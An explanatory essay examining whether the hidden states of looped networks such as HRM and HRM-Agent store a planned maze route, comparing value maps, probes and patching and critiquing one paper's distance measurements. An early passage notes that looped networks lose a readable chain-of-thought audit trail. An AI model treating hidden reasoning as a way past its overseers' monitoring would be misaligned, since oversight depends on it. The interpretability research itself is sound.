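# Do the hidden states of looped reasoning networks contain a planned path to the goal?

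## Looped networks and the question of what their hidden states hold

A looped network is a neural network that runs the same layers repeatedly before it gives an output, whereas an ordinary network runs each layer once. Its layers produce an array of numbers, called the hidden state, which it feeds back into the same layers with the same weights, sometimes dozens of times. The idea is decades old, but it drew new attention when *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a looped network of 27 million parameters (HRM for short) that solved hard Sudokus and large mazes after training on about 1,000 examples of each. The language models in the paper's comparison solved none.

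In October 2025, Dang and Rawlinson's *HRM-Agent* adapted the design to an agent that walks through mazes whose doors open and close. The agent picks one move at a time, and its training never required it to output a route. Dang and Rawlinson nevertheless hypothesised that its hidden state contains part or all of the planned path to the goal, and they took the distances between its successive hidden states as support.

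The answer matters to anyone who wants to oversee such an agent. Many language models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer (a "chain of thought", or CoT), and a person can read those steps. A looped network works on arrays of numbers and writes nothing until it is done, which Rodrigues and Kang (2026) say in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* "removes its most accessible audit trail". *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes the same loss in language models that reason in continuous states instead of words. A plan stored in the hidden state would restore some of this oversight, because someone with the right decoder could see where the agent is heading before it moves. No decoder could recover a route from a state that holds only enough to rank the next four moves.

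The design has also spread beyond puzzles. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, partly in the hope of capturing kinds of reasoning that are hard to express in words. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* is a one-billion-parameter language model based on the HRM design. Planned paths are still easier to look for in mazes, because a researcher can compute the correct route and compare it with what is decoded from the hidden state.

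### One maze through the network

The mazes in Maze-Hard, the test set that Wang and colleagues built, are grids of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell is wall, free space, start or goal, and the shortest route from start to goal is always more than 110 steps long. HRM has to output the same grid with that route marked on it. A valid but longer route counts as wrong.

The grid first becomes a list of 900 tokens, one symbol per cell, read row by row. An input network, f_I, then replaces each symbol with a vector of 512 numbers. The result, x, stays the same while the network works on this maze.

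HRM keeps two hidden states, a fast one called z_L (L for low-level) and a slow one called z_H (H for high-level). Each has a 512-number vector for every cell, which makes about 460,000 numbers apiece. Both begin from values that Wang and colleagues drew at random once and then held fixed, so at the outset they contain nothing about this particular maze. Two rules change them:

```
z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)      T times in a row
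z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)         then once
```

The fast rule, f_L, and the slow rule, f_H, are small transformers of four layers each. (In a transformer, the vector at each position can draw on the vectors at all the others, so a cell in one corner of the maze can affect a cell in the opposite corner.) The fast rule combines the maze, the current slow state and the fast state's previous value. The slow rule has no direct access to the maze, so z_H receives information about the walls only through z_L. T fast updates and one slow update make a cycle, and N cycles make a forward pass. Wang and colleagues set both T and N to two, so a single pass has six evaluations, in the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) writes out this pass line by line in *Less is More*.

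The input x enters at every fast update, not only at the start. Geiping and colleagues do the same in their language model. They explain that having the input present on every pass lets the hidden state settle somewhere that depends on the problem, regardless of its random starting values.

Repeating the same computation might suit mazes. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest routes, spreads outward from the start one ring of cells at a time, applying the same rule in each round. A longer route needs more rounds but no new rule. A looped network could in principle learn something similar, but the equations do not show whether HRM has.

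After the last cycle, an output network, f_O, multiplies each cell's vector in z_H by a matrix and turns the result into probabilities over the possible symbols. HRM then fills each cell of the grid with its most likely symbol. That completes what Wang and colleagues call a segment. HRM can then stop or run another segment on the same maze, starting from the hidden states it just produced, up to a limit of 16 segments. The network has eight layers, and by Jolicoeur-Martineau's count a full run of 16 segments amounts to 384 layers of computation.

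Wang and colleagues also applied the output network in the middle of a run to see what answer it would produce from the hidden states. On mazes, the first pictures showed several candidate paths. Blocked and roundabout paths then disappeared, and an outline of the solution appeared, which later updates refined. The researchers present this analysis as preliminary and leave open what algorithm produces the pattern.

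*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* describes HRM's slow module as responsible for "slow, abstract planning", but that description is weak evidence that the module's hidden states contain a plan. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that a plain transformer of the same size as the two modules came within about five percentage points of HRM on a set of grid puzzles, while running two segments instead of one added 13 points. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model later replaced the two modules with one two-layer network that makes both updates. With about a quarter of HRM's parameters, it solved 85.3% of the Maze-Hard test mazes, against 74.5% for HRM. It still keeps two arrays, but Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets them more modestly, with z_H as the current answer in encoded form and z_L as working memory for improving it.

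### Recurrent steps and environment steps

The maze stays fixed while HRM works on it. HRM-Agent moves through a maze that changes, so it works on two timescales, the turns it takes in the maze and the loops it runs within each turn. At each turn it receives an observation of 121 tokens that shows the walls, the doors, the goal and its own position. It loops on that observation, picks a direction and moves one square. A door may open or shut before the next observation arrives.

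A recurrent step is one update of the hidden state while the observation stays the same, and an environment step is one move in the maze. A walk of ten moves therefore contains ten runs of looping, each with several recurrent steps.

This raises a design question that did not arise for HRM, which is where the hidden state should start when a new observation comes in. Dang and Rawlinson trained some agents whose hidden state starts from its final value at the previous environment step (a carried state) and others whose hidden state starts from a random vector every time (a reset state). If the hidden state does hold a route and no door has moved, a carried state still holds a nearly complete answer, minus the square just crossed. An agent with a reset state has to rebuild the route from the observation, which it can do because the observation shows the whole maze. The agent therefore does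 not strictly need memory, which is part of what makes the comparison informative.

Training corrects a network by tracing an output error back through the computation that produced it. Dang and Rawlinson cut off this tracing between environment steps, so when the agent misjudges its fifth move, the correction does not reach back to what the network put into the state at its fourth. The network can learn to use the state carried over from the previous move, but training does not shape the state at one move to help with the next. Any plan that lasts from move to move would therefore be a by-product of choosing each move well.

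### A whole route or a single move

When HRM solves a Maze-Hard maze, the final z_H must represent the route. This follows from HRM's design and training, without an experiment. Training compares all 900 output cells with the correct grid, and the output network is a single matrix applied to z_H cell by cell. So when HRM marks the right route, a weighted sum of each cell's numbers in the final z_H must be enough to distinguish cells on the route from cells off it. z_H then marks a set of cells without an order, but anyone can recover the order by following them from start to goal. This argument applies only to the final state on mazes that HRM solves, not to earlier states, and HRM never moves along the route it finds.

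For HRM-Agent, Dang and Rawlinson replaced the output network with one that gives four numbers, one for each direction. Each number, called a Q-value, estimates the reward still to come if the agent moves that way and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent moves in the direction with the highest Q-value.

Predicting Q-values correctly requires little information about the route. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, which is multiplied by 0.95 for each further move of delay. If the agent is ten moves from the goal and the doors stay as they are, a step along the shortest route leaves nine moves to go, so the correct Q-value is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 0.63. A step directly away leaves eleven, so the correct value is 0.95 to the eleventh power, or about 0.57. Training pushes the four outputs toward numbers like these, which depend on the distance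 to the goal but don't specify which squares the agent will cross after the next one.

Dang and Rawlinson still expect a route because, they argue, the best next move depends on knowing a viable path to the distant goal. They are partly right, since the network cannot arrive at 0.63 without computing something about the squares in between. But the distance from each square to the goal would be enough, and a network that has those distances can pick its move without singling out one route.

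In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer that, like HRM-Agent, learns from rewards to choose actions. Its tasks include box-pushing puzzles. It stops looping once its probabilities for the next action have nearly stopped changing, a rule that does not depend on later moves.

HRM's training therefore guarantees that a route can be decoded from its final state on Maze-Hard, whereas decoding one from an agent of this second kind would be a real finding. Results from one kind of network do not carry over to the other without further argument.

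### The measuring tools

The HRM-Agent argument uses distances between hidden states, which are the simplest thing to measure. The usual distance is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding entries of two arrays. For the arrays (2, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 2), the squared differences are 0, 4 and 1, and their mean is about 1.67. A value near zero means that the two arrays are almost the same, but the calculation does not take into account what their entries represent.

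If successive hidden states get closer together, the network may be approaching a fixed point, a hidden state that another pass leaves unchanged. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, write a whole HRM segment as one function F, so a fixed point satisfies z* = F(z*, x). Wang and colleagues relied on fixed points to justify a shortcut in training, although HRM does not always settle into one.

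To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen fact about the maze from recorded hidden states. Rodrigues and Kang, for instance, trained probes on HRM's states to predict whether a cell is a wall and whether it lies on the path. A probe that does well on mazes it was not trained on shows that the information can be extracted from the states, but finding out whether HRM's own layers use it requires an intervention.

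Ablation is a blunter intervention: the experimenter removes part of the hidden state mid-run and observes what the network can no longer do. Rodrigues and Kang set all of z_H to zero at chosen steps, and in other runs removed only the component along a direction identified by a probe. They compared removing the probe's direction with removing random directions, to check whether any damage was specific to the probe's direction.

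A transplant, also called patching, replaces the hidden state instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the network on two mazes, copies all or part of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output shifts toward the first maze's route, the copied numbers carried information about that route and the later computation used it. With a walking agent, the experimenter watches which way it goes.

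## What counts as a plan, and what else could produce the right next move

A probe can find only what an experimenter has trained it to find. Before anyone looks for a route in a hidden state, it helps to know what else might be in there that would let an agent choose well. There are at least six possibilities:

- the next move and nothing else
- return estimates, which give the reward still to come for each move the agent could make now (HRM-Agent's Q-values are return estimates)
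- a value map, which has a number for every square: its distance from the goal, or the reward still to come from there
- a best-move map, which has an arrow for every square, including squares the agent will never visit
- the set of squares that a search has reached so far, before it has found a way through
- one particular route from the agent to the goal

### One maze, two routes

In the maze below, the agent stands at A and has to reach G. Each # is a wall, D is a door, and F is the fork where the two routes split.

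```
#  #  .  .  .  D  .  .  G
#  #  .  #  #  #  #  #  .
A  .  F  #  #  #  #  #  .
#  #  .  #  #  #  #  #  .
#  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The upper route, through the door, takes ten moves, and the lower route takes fourteen. Written as distances, the value map before and after the door closes is:

```
door open                       door closed

 #  #  6  5  4  3  2  1  0       #  # 14 15 16  #  2  1  0
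 #  #  7  #  #  #  #  #  1       #  # 13  #  #  #  #  #  1
10  9  8  #  #  #  #  #  2      14 13 12  #  #  #  #  #  2
 #  #  9  #  #  #  #  #  3       #  # 11  #  #  #  #  #  3
 #  # 10  9  8  7  6  5  4       #  # 10  9  8  7  6  5  4
```

The best-move map follows from it. The asterisk marks a corner from which both ways round are equally short.

```
door open                       door closed

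 #  #  →  →  →  →  →  →  G       #  #  ↓  ←  ←  #  →  →  G
 #  #  ↑  #  #  #  #  #  ↑       #  #  ↓  #  #  #  #  #  ↑
 →  →  ↑  #  #  #  #  #  ↑       →  →  ↓  #  #  #  #  #  ↑
 #  #  ↑  #  #  #  #  #  ↑       #  #  ↓  #  #  #  #  #  ↑
 #  #  *  →  →  →  →  →  ↑       #  #  →  →  →  →  →  →  ↑
```

For an agent at A, the six possible contents are then:

| Content | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
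| Next move only | right | right |
| Return estimates | right 0.63; up, down and left 0.59 each | right 0.51; up, down and left 0.48 each |
| Value map | 10 at A, 8 at F | 14 at A, 12 at F |
| Best-move map | up at F | down at F, with new arrows on five more squares above and below it |
| Squares reached by a search, five rounds out from the goal | 11 squares, A not among them | 8 squares, A not among them |
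| One route | right 2, up 2, right 6 | right 2, down 2, right 6, up 4 |

The return estimates use HRM-Agent's rewards. With the door open, A is ten moves from the goal, so a move to the right is worth 0.63, as in the earlier example. The other three moves run into walls. HRM-Agent loses 0.01 for trying to walk into an obstacle and is still ten moves from the goal, so each of those moves is worth 0.95 × 0.63 − 0.01, or about 0.59. These figures assume that the door stays as it is. In HRM-Agent's mazes, doors open and close at random, so correct estimates for the two situations would be somewhat closer together.

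The agent has to move right to reach the fork whether the door is open or closed. Closing the door would therefore change the later route but not a state that held only the next move. A state with any of the other five contents would change. If the agent were already at F, closing the door would also change its next move, from up to down.

In other positions, the contents that change together here can change separately. Suppose the agent has gone through the door and is one square from the goal when the door closes behind it. Its next move, return estimates and route all stay the same, while both maps change on the far side of the door. Or suppose the goal is two squares lower, so that both ways round take twelve moves from A. If the stored route runs through the door and the door closes, the route has to change, but the next move and the return estimates at A do not.

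Equally short routes are common. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) reports at least 512 shortest routes in every Maze-Hard training maze used for development. A value map does not distinguish between these routes.

### The argument from necessity

Dang and Rawlinson's reason for expecting a route can be laid out in four steps, of which they leave the third unstated:

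1. In both of their mazes, the best next move depends on a viable path to the distant goal.
2. The trained agent makes good moves. It reaches the goal in about 99% of episodes, in close to the fewest moves possible.
3. Whatever the choice depends on has to be in the hidden state, because the output network reads nothing else.
4. So the hidden state contains part or all of the path.

The first step is partly right. At F the correct move depends on a door five squares away, so a rule that looks only at the neighbouring squares will fail. Dead-end filling, a cleverer local rule, also fails. It blocks off any square that has only one open neighbour, unless that square is the start or the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. In a maze with a single solution, this leaves the correct route. It works in the maze above when the door is closed, but when the door is open there are no dead ends,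 so both routes remain. Hoover and colleagues' model had learned dead-end filling on mazes with one solution each and solved all of those, but without anywhere to store distances it solved none of the Maze-Hard test mazes.

The first step is not always literally true, though. In Dang and Rawlinson's random maze, closed doors can cut the agent off from the goal, and it then has to wait for one to open. The agent still has a best move, such as going towards a door that may open soon, but the state can't contain a viable path because none exists at that point.

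The larger problem is that the right move at F can depend on the path without the agent having to represent the path to choose the move. The move depends on the path in the sense that a different move would be right if the path were blocked. *Navigation functions* (LaValle, 2020) gives an everyday example. In many airport terminals, the gate numbers rise with distance from the exit, so a traveller can get out by walking towards lower numbers, without having a route in mind.

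The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because "part" of a path might be only its first square, and any agent that can choose its next move has that. The hypothesis is interesting only if the state holds information specifically about the moves after the next one.

An agent might also have memorised the right moves in its weights during training. This is a real concern in the simpler of the two environments, which has four connected rooms whose layout never changes. Dang and Rawlinson built the random maze largely to make memorisation implausible, and it probably does, because there are so many possible layouts.

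### Distances that spread from the goal

Value iteration is a standard method that gets every move right without storing a route. It gives each square s a value V(s), the reward still to come from there, and improves all the values in repeated rounds:

```
V_new(s) = max over moves a of [ R(s,a) + γ × Σ P(s'|s,a) V_old(s') ]
```

R(s,a) is the immediate reward for making move a from square s, γ is the discount (0.95 for HRM-Agent), and P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the move leads to square s'. In a maze with fixed doors, each move leads to one known square, so the sum reduces to the value of that square.

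Suppose every value in the two-route maze starts at zero and entering the goal earns 1. After one round, the two squares next to the goal have a value of 1. After two rounds, their neighbours have 0.95, and the values keep spreading one square per round until A gets 0.63 in the tenth. An agent at F can now compare the square above it, worth about 0.74, with the square below, worth 0.66, and go up. If the door closes and the calculation runs again, the square above is worth 0.54 and the square below 0.60, so the agent goes down. It makes the same comparison at each new square and reaches the goal by the shortest route, although the calculation never lists the squares between F and G.

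LaValle gives the conditions under which following such numbers always leads to the goal. Written as distances, the numbers must be zero at the goal and infinite at exactly the squares from which the goal cannot be reached. From every other square, the best move must lead to a lower number. Since the number falls with every move, the agent cannot go in circles or get stuck.

A looped network is well suited to this calculation. In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) showed that one round of value iteration amounts to a convolution, which computes new numbers for each square from the squares around it, and a second step that keeps the largest. Repeating these two steps K times with the same weights performs K rounds. They built a network around this loop and trained it to navigate, choosing K in proportion to the size of the grid so that information from the goal could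 reach every square. They note that the part of the network that picks the move needs only the values of the squares next to the agent.

Value iteration networks work well in mazes. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested one on 32-by-32 grids against DRC, their own recurrent network, which has no built-in planning method. After a million training steps, the value iteration network solved 80% of the grids and DRC solved 30%. After ten million, the figures were 97% and 99%. The value iteration network did much worse on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After a billion steps it solved 56% of the levels, against 99% for DRC. This is probably because the right move in Sokoban depends on where all the boxes are, so one number per square is not enough. A route found inside a Sokoban network would therefore be weaker evidence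 about a maze agent than it might seem, because a maze agent could use the easier method of storing one number per square.

Hoover and colleagues' model for Maze-Hard holds several of the six contents in turn. It has one hidden number per open square, and each update replaces that number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers (plus 1 at the goal) divided by a learned constant greater than four. If all the numbers start at zero, a square at distance d from the goal first becomes nonzero after d + 1 updates. So while the numbers are still settling, the nonzero squares are those that a search from the goal has reached so far. Once settled, the numbers fall off with distance from the goal and form a value map. Pointing each square at its highest-weighted neighbour then gives a best-move map, in which all the arrows eventually lead to the goal.

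The model produces the route only in a second calculation, which starts with every open square switched on and switches squares off from the tips of the branches inward until one path remains. With 29 learned parameters, it solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes. The second calculation is needed because Maze-Hard requires a marked route. An agent that only had to choose its next step could stop after the first. The researchers designed both stages by hand, so the model does not show what HRM or HRM-Agent has learned, but it does show that the alternatives to a stored route can be very simple.

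### What the training signal asks for

HRM-Agent's training never asks for a route either. When the agent makes a move, Q-learning nudges its estimate for that move towards a target:

```
y = r + 0.95 × (the highest Q-value at the next square)
```

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and the second term drops out when the episode ends. The target has the same form as the value iteration update. In both, the estimate for one square comes from the best estimate at the next one, and nothing in the formula refers to the squares after that. (Q-learning applies it during training, to adjust the weights. A network that had learned value iteration would apply something like it on every pass, to the hidden state.)

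The target does rule out the first of the six contents, a state that holds only the next move. The agent has to output about 0.63 for its best move at ten steps from the goal and about 0.51 at fourteen. The output network computes these values from the hidden state, so different values require different states. When a door closes and adds four moves to the journey, the final state of a well-trained agent therefore has to change, even if it contains only four return estimates.

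Dang and Rawlinson predicted that the state would move a long way when the agent needed a new path and less when the old path still worked. If the state held return estimates instead of a plan, we would also expect it to move more when a new path was needed, but not necessarily a long way, since a small shift might be enough to change an estimate from 0.63 to 0.51.

A network can also represent return estimates without using them to choose its moves. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), linear probes read the values of the four possible moves from the hidden states of language-model agents on a grid task, but the ranking of those values did not determine what the agents did. HRM-Agent does use its Q-values, because outside training it always takes the move with the highest one. No similar rule guarantees that it would use a map or a route if its hidden states contained one.

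### Definitions of planning

So far "plan" has meant a particular sequence of future moves that the agent uses to choose its actions. Not everyone uses the word this way, and some of the disagreement over whether networks plan is about the definition.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define plans as sequences of potential future actions. They say an agent is planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They conclude that a Sokoban agent meets all three conditions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts how the environment will respond. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement, which would have excluded both their agent and HRM-Agent from the start.

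An agent that ran value iteration would only partly satisfy these conditions. Its value estimates reflect the consequences of moves and guide its actions, but it never forms a sequence of moves. It would still count as planning under a neuroscience definition by Mattar and Lengyel, which Bush and colleagues cite. That definition describes planning as selecting "an action or sequence of actions" by how desirable the outcomes are, so an agent with only return estimates can qualify.

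Guez and colleagues look for three properties in an agent's behaviour, rather than examining its internal workings. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planning program almost perfectly. The first property is that the agent should generalise to new layouts, because an agent that works out its answer on the spot does not need to have seen the layout before. It should also learn from little data, because the rules of a game are easier to learn than the right answer for every position. Finally, it should do better with more time to think.

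They tested the third property by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a Sokoban level, so the network kept computing on an unchanged board. DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

These are reasonable signs that an agent computes its answer rather than memorising it. They do not distinguish a route from a value map, because an agent running value iteration should have all three properties. The same few rules apply to any layout, and the network has little else to learn. Extra time also helps. In the two-route maze with the door open, an agent at F limited to six rounds would have a zero for each of the three open squares next to it. A seventh round would give the square above it a nonzero value and settle the choice.

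*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. It defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, comparing their predicted outcomes and picking the best. A network might hold a single plan and improve it without comparing it with another.

They also set two conditions for a hidden state to represent a plan. Given the current hidden state and a hypothetical later situation, a simple model such as a linear classifier must be able to predict what the agent would do in that situation, and changing the hidden state must change the agent's behaviour to match. These conditions are demanding, but a best-move map could meet them without containing any sequence of moves, because it gives a move for every square the agent might reach.

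### Is a complete best-move map a plan?

There is an established tradition of counting more than sequences of actions as plans. *A plan* (LaValle, 2020) also includes rules that give an action for each state, which engineers call feedback plans and which are useful when nobody can predict which states will come up. Anyone who accepts these rules as plans has to accept value maps too, since *Computing navigation functions* (LaValle, 2020) shows that either can be recovered from the other and calls them "interchangeable representations of feedback plans". Tamar and colleagues likewise say that the values of all the states contain all the information about the optimal plan.

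The broad sense of "plan" has some appeal for HRM-Agent, because the doors in its mazes open and close without warning. A state in LaValle's sense includes the doors as well as the agent's position, so a full feedback plan for a random maze with five doors would need an arrow for every square under each of the 32 combinations of open and closed doors. But the best-move map drawn above covers only one combination. When the door closes, the map's arrow at F points the wrong way, and the map has to be recomputed, just as a stored route would.

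In ordinary use, by contrast, a plan is about what someone is going to do. Austin Tate's 1999 definition, quoted in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, describes a plan as a representation of future behaviour, usually a set of actions with constraints on their timing. A best-move map fits this poorly because it is the same wherever the agent stands. In the two-route maze, an agent starting from A will never visit half the squares, and the map doesn't distinguish those squares from the ones it will visit.

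The difference matters less to someone who wants to oversee the agent. Anyone who decoded the map could forecast the route by following the arrows from A, as long as the doors didn't move and there were no ties. Return estimates don't allow such a forecast. But Dang and Rawlinson make the narrower claim that the state contains the path, and a state could hold a perfect best-move map without containing the path.

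Real networks may also fall between the categories. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found numbers in a Sokoban network that mark the squares a box will cross and the direction it will take, and they describe these numbers as a stored path. They add that the numbers behave somewhat like Q-values, in that targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and both effects spread along the path. But correct return estimates would shrink as the path gets longer if every step carries a penalty, and these numbers do not. The network favours short paths because they tend to link up first.

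We can tell a stored route from a best-move map by looking at squares off the route. Bush and colleagues found little sign that their agent stored a timed list of moves (left in one step, up in two), so they describe its plan square by square. For each square, they ask which way the agent will next step onto it, if ever. If the hidden states store a route, most of the maze should decode as "never", whereas if they store a best-move map, even squares the agent will not visit should have arrows pointing towards the goal.

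## How HRM-Agent's hidden states were measured, and what was found

Dang and Rawlinson tested their hypothesis by recording HRM-Agent's hidden states while trained agents walked through mazes, then calculating how far each state was from the one the network finally used to choose its move. They did not decode anything from the states.

### The agent and its two mazes

The first environment has four connected rooms, with one door closed at any time. At each step, there is a 5% chance that the environment re-chooses which door is closed. The second environment is a random maze with ten added walls and five doors, which open and close as the agent walks. The average journey in both takes about ten moves, far fewer than in Maze-Hard. About 40% of ten-move walks through the four rooms include at least one new choice of door (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Episodes last at most 80 moves.

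The network has 541,186 parameters, about a fiftieth of HRM's 27 million. It keeps HRM's layers and cycles, but each cell's vector has 64 numbers instead of 512, so z_H and z_L each contain about 7,700 numbers. Dang and Rawlinson ran every experiment on a single NVIDIA L4 graphics card, so repeating the work would be cheap.

The agents learned by Q-learning, with the target given earlier. A slow-moving copy of the network supplied the Q-values in that target, a common way to keep it stable. The agents' moves were all random at first, and the random share fell to 15% during training. The hidden-state measurements come from separate validation episodes, in which the network does not learn.

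Dang and Rawlinson also switched off HRM's ability to decide when to stop looping. Wang and colleagues had given the original network a second small output that uses the final z_H to estimate the value of halting and the value of running another segment. In training, the reward for halting is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. With this feature off, HRM-Agent loops for the same number of steps on every observation, however difficult the next move is. The measurements require this because they compare states from many environment steps at the same point in the loop.

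Dang and Rawlinson trained the carried and reset variants five times each. Agents that carried the state forward needed fewer environment steps to learn. Before the experiments, Dang and Rawlinson did not know whether carrying it forward would help or harm training. The trained agents succeed about 99% of the time, so the measurements come from networks that had learned the task.

### From hidden states to curves

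At each environment step, the agent loops on one observation and produces a series of hidden states, z¹ to z^NT, where NT is N × T, the number of fast updates in a pass. Dang and Rawlinson computed the mean squared error (MSE) between each state and the final one, separately for z_H and z_L.

They then sorted the environment steps into four groups, according to whether the agent had a carried or a reset state and whether any door had changed since the previous environment step. Within each group, they took the median distance at every recurrent step. A median keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the curve. A second plot measures distance from the first state instead of to the last one. Written out, the two measurements are:

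```
convergence:  C(i) = median over environment steps of MSE(z^i, z^NT)
divergence:   D(i) = median over environment steps of MSE(z^1, z^i)
```

The last point of the convergence curve compares the final state with itself, so it is always zero, and Dang and Rawlinson left it off the plot. The divergence curve starts at zero because its first point also compares a state with itself. They plotted convergence for both environments and divergence only for the random maze.

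The carried and reset curves come from different trained networks, which raises the question of whether their distances are comparable. A network that simply used larger numbers would show larger distances. HRM largely prevents this by rescaling each cell's vector after every layer so that the average of its squared entries is 1. If HRM-Agent keeps that rescaling, the MSE between two vectors a and b for the same cell is:

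```
MSE(a, b) = mean(a²) + mean(b²) − 2 × mean(a × b)
          = 2 − 2 cos θ
```

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 for identical vectors, about 2 for unrelated ones and at most 4, whichever network they come from. Two networks could still differ in how widely their states spread across mazes. Comparing the curves with and without door changes avoids this problem, because both come from the same networks.

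### The predictions

Dang and Rawlinson set out what they would expect to see if the hidden state contained the path:

- After a door change that calls for a different path, the first state should be very different from the final one.
- After a door change that leaves the path alone, the first state should be closer to the final one.
- A reset state should change a great deal at first, because it starts from a random vector.
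- A carried state should start closer to its final value and get there sooner, if the agent benefits from the plan it already has.

The prediction about reset states would hold for almost any network that does something useful with its input, because a random vector contains no information about the maze. The predictions about door changes are a more specific test for a planned route. But Dang and Rawlinson did not separate door changes that affect the path from those that don't, and they warn that this will dilute any effect they measure.

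### The results

Dang and Rawlinson say the curves broadly agree with these expectations. In both environments, the first state was closer to the final state when the agent's state was carried forward than when it was reset. With a carried state, this distance was larger if a door had changed. In the random maze, carried states also converged faster than reset states, whether or not a door had changed. Dang and Rawlinson do not report a similar speed-up for the four rooms.

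On the divergence plot, the final hidden state was much closer to the first when the agent carried its state forward. Carrying the state forward affected this distance more than whether a door had changed.

In the four-rooms plot, the distance between z_H and its final value also peaks at recurrent step 4, which none of the predictions covers. Dang and Rawlinson call the peak a consistent feature of the dynamics in this environment and note that it coincides with the second update of the slow module, but they do not explain it. It is a little surprising given how HRM is supposed to work, because it means the slow state moved away from its final value before coming back. On Sudoku, Wang and colleagues found that the slow state settled steadily, while the fast state jumped each time the slow one updated. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because Wang and colleagues measured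 the size of each change, not the distance to the final value.

The peak also makes it harder to tell what counts as one recurrent step on these plots. In the original HRM, with T set to two, z_H changes only every second step, so its second update does fall on step 4, but z_H at step 1 would still be its starting value. Dang and Rawlinson state that they took their first measurement after the first forward pass. Whether z_H had been updated by then matters for the comparison with reset agents, because if the first z_H on the plot were still the random starting vector, it would almost automatically be far from the final state.

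### The case for a stored path

Dang and Rawlinson conclude that the results "support the belief that the agent is constructing a representation of the path", and say the agent then generates its next action from this plan. In the abstract, they claim only that HRM-Agent is "successfully reusing computation from earlier environment time-steps". An agent could reuse computation without storing a route, so evidence of reuse doesn't necessarily show that the agent represents a path.

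There is still a reasonable case for the stronger claim. An agent that remembers its route has almost nothing to recompute while the doors stay the same, so after one pass its state should be close to the final one. A carried state is closer than a reset one. When a door changes, part of the remembered route may be useless, and the state after one pass is further from the final one. This also happens in random mazes, where the agent is unlikely to be following a memorised path.

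Carrying the hidden state forward from one move to the next helped, even though training did not shape the state at one move to be useful for the next. The simplest explanation is that much of what the network works out for one move still applies to the next, as a route would. Dang and Rawlinson value carrying the state forward for what they call "continuity of intent", meaning that the agent does not treat each moment as an entirely new problem.

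They also think settling quickly could be harmful early in training, because it might keep the hidden states from varying enough. If this happens on harder problems, they suggest carrying the state forward only some of the time, at random.

### One distance on two plots

Dang and Rawlinson present the divergence plot as further evidence, but its main result repeats one from the convergence plot. A small example shows why. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and goes through four recurrent steps:

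| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| MSE to the final state | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| MSE from the first state | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The first convergence value and the last divergence value are both 10, because both measure the distance between (4, 2) and (0, 0). In the notation above:

```
C(1) = median of MSE(z^1, z^NT) = D(NT)
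```

This holds for every environment step, so it also holds for the median over any group of steps. The values in the two plots could differ slightly if the plots used different samples of environment steps, but for no other reason.

The divergence plot does add information between its first and last points. At step 2 in the example, the two distances are 4 and 2, and neither can be worked out from the other. These middle points could therefore show whether the state moves directly to its final value or takes a detour. But Dang and Rawlinson draw their conclusion from the end of the curve, where the final state is closer to the first one in agents with a carried state, which the convergence plot for the random maze had already shown.

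The faster convergence may also partly reflect the smaller starting distance. Suppose the distance to the final state halves at every recurrent step in both kinds of agent, but starts at 1 with a reset state and at 0.25 with a carried one. The carried state reaches 0.125 after one step and the reset state after three, although both converge at the same rate. To show that a carried state speeds up convergence itself, one would have to divide each curve by its starting value before comparing them.

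Dang and Rawlinson also read the divergence plot as evidence that a carried state makes the agent's actions more consistent with its plan from the previous environment step. But neither measurement compares the two environment steps. Both begin at z¹, after the network has made one pass over the new observation. A network could replace its old route during that pass and then hardly change. Both plots would then show small distances, even if the new route had nothing in common with the old one. A more direct test would compare the final states of consecutive environment steps, or check whether the planned route still goes the same way round.

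### Door changes that do and do not matter

Because the curves show medians, pooling all the door changes can hide the size of the effect as well as dilute it. Suppose 30 of every 100 door changes alter the route, and each of these moves the hidden state further than any of the other 70. The overall median still falls among the 70 irrelevant changes, at about their 71st percentile. It would be the same whether the other 30 moved the state a little further or vastly further.

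A higher median after a door change could therefore arise in two ways. The irrelevant changes might have no effect, while the relevant ones raise the median from the 50th percentile of the rest to the 71st, which would fit a stored route. Or the irrelevant changes might themselves move the hidden state, perhaps because it records which doors are open. The pooled curves cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the first two predictions on Dang and Rawlinson's list depend on which is correct.

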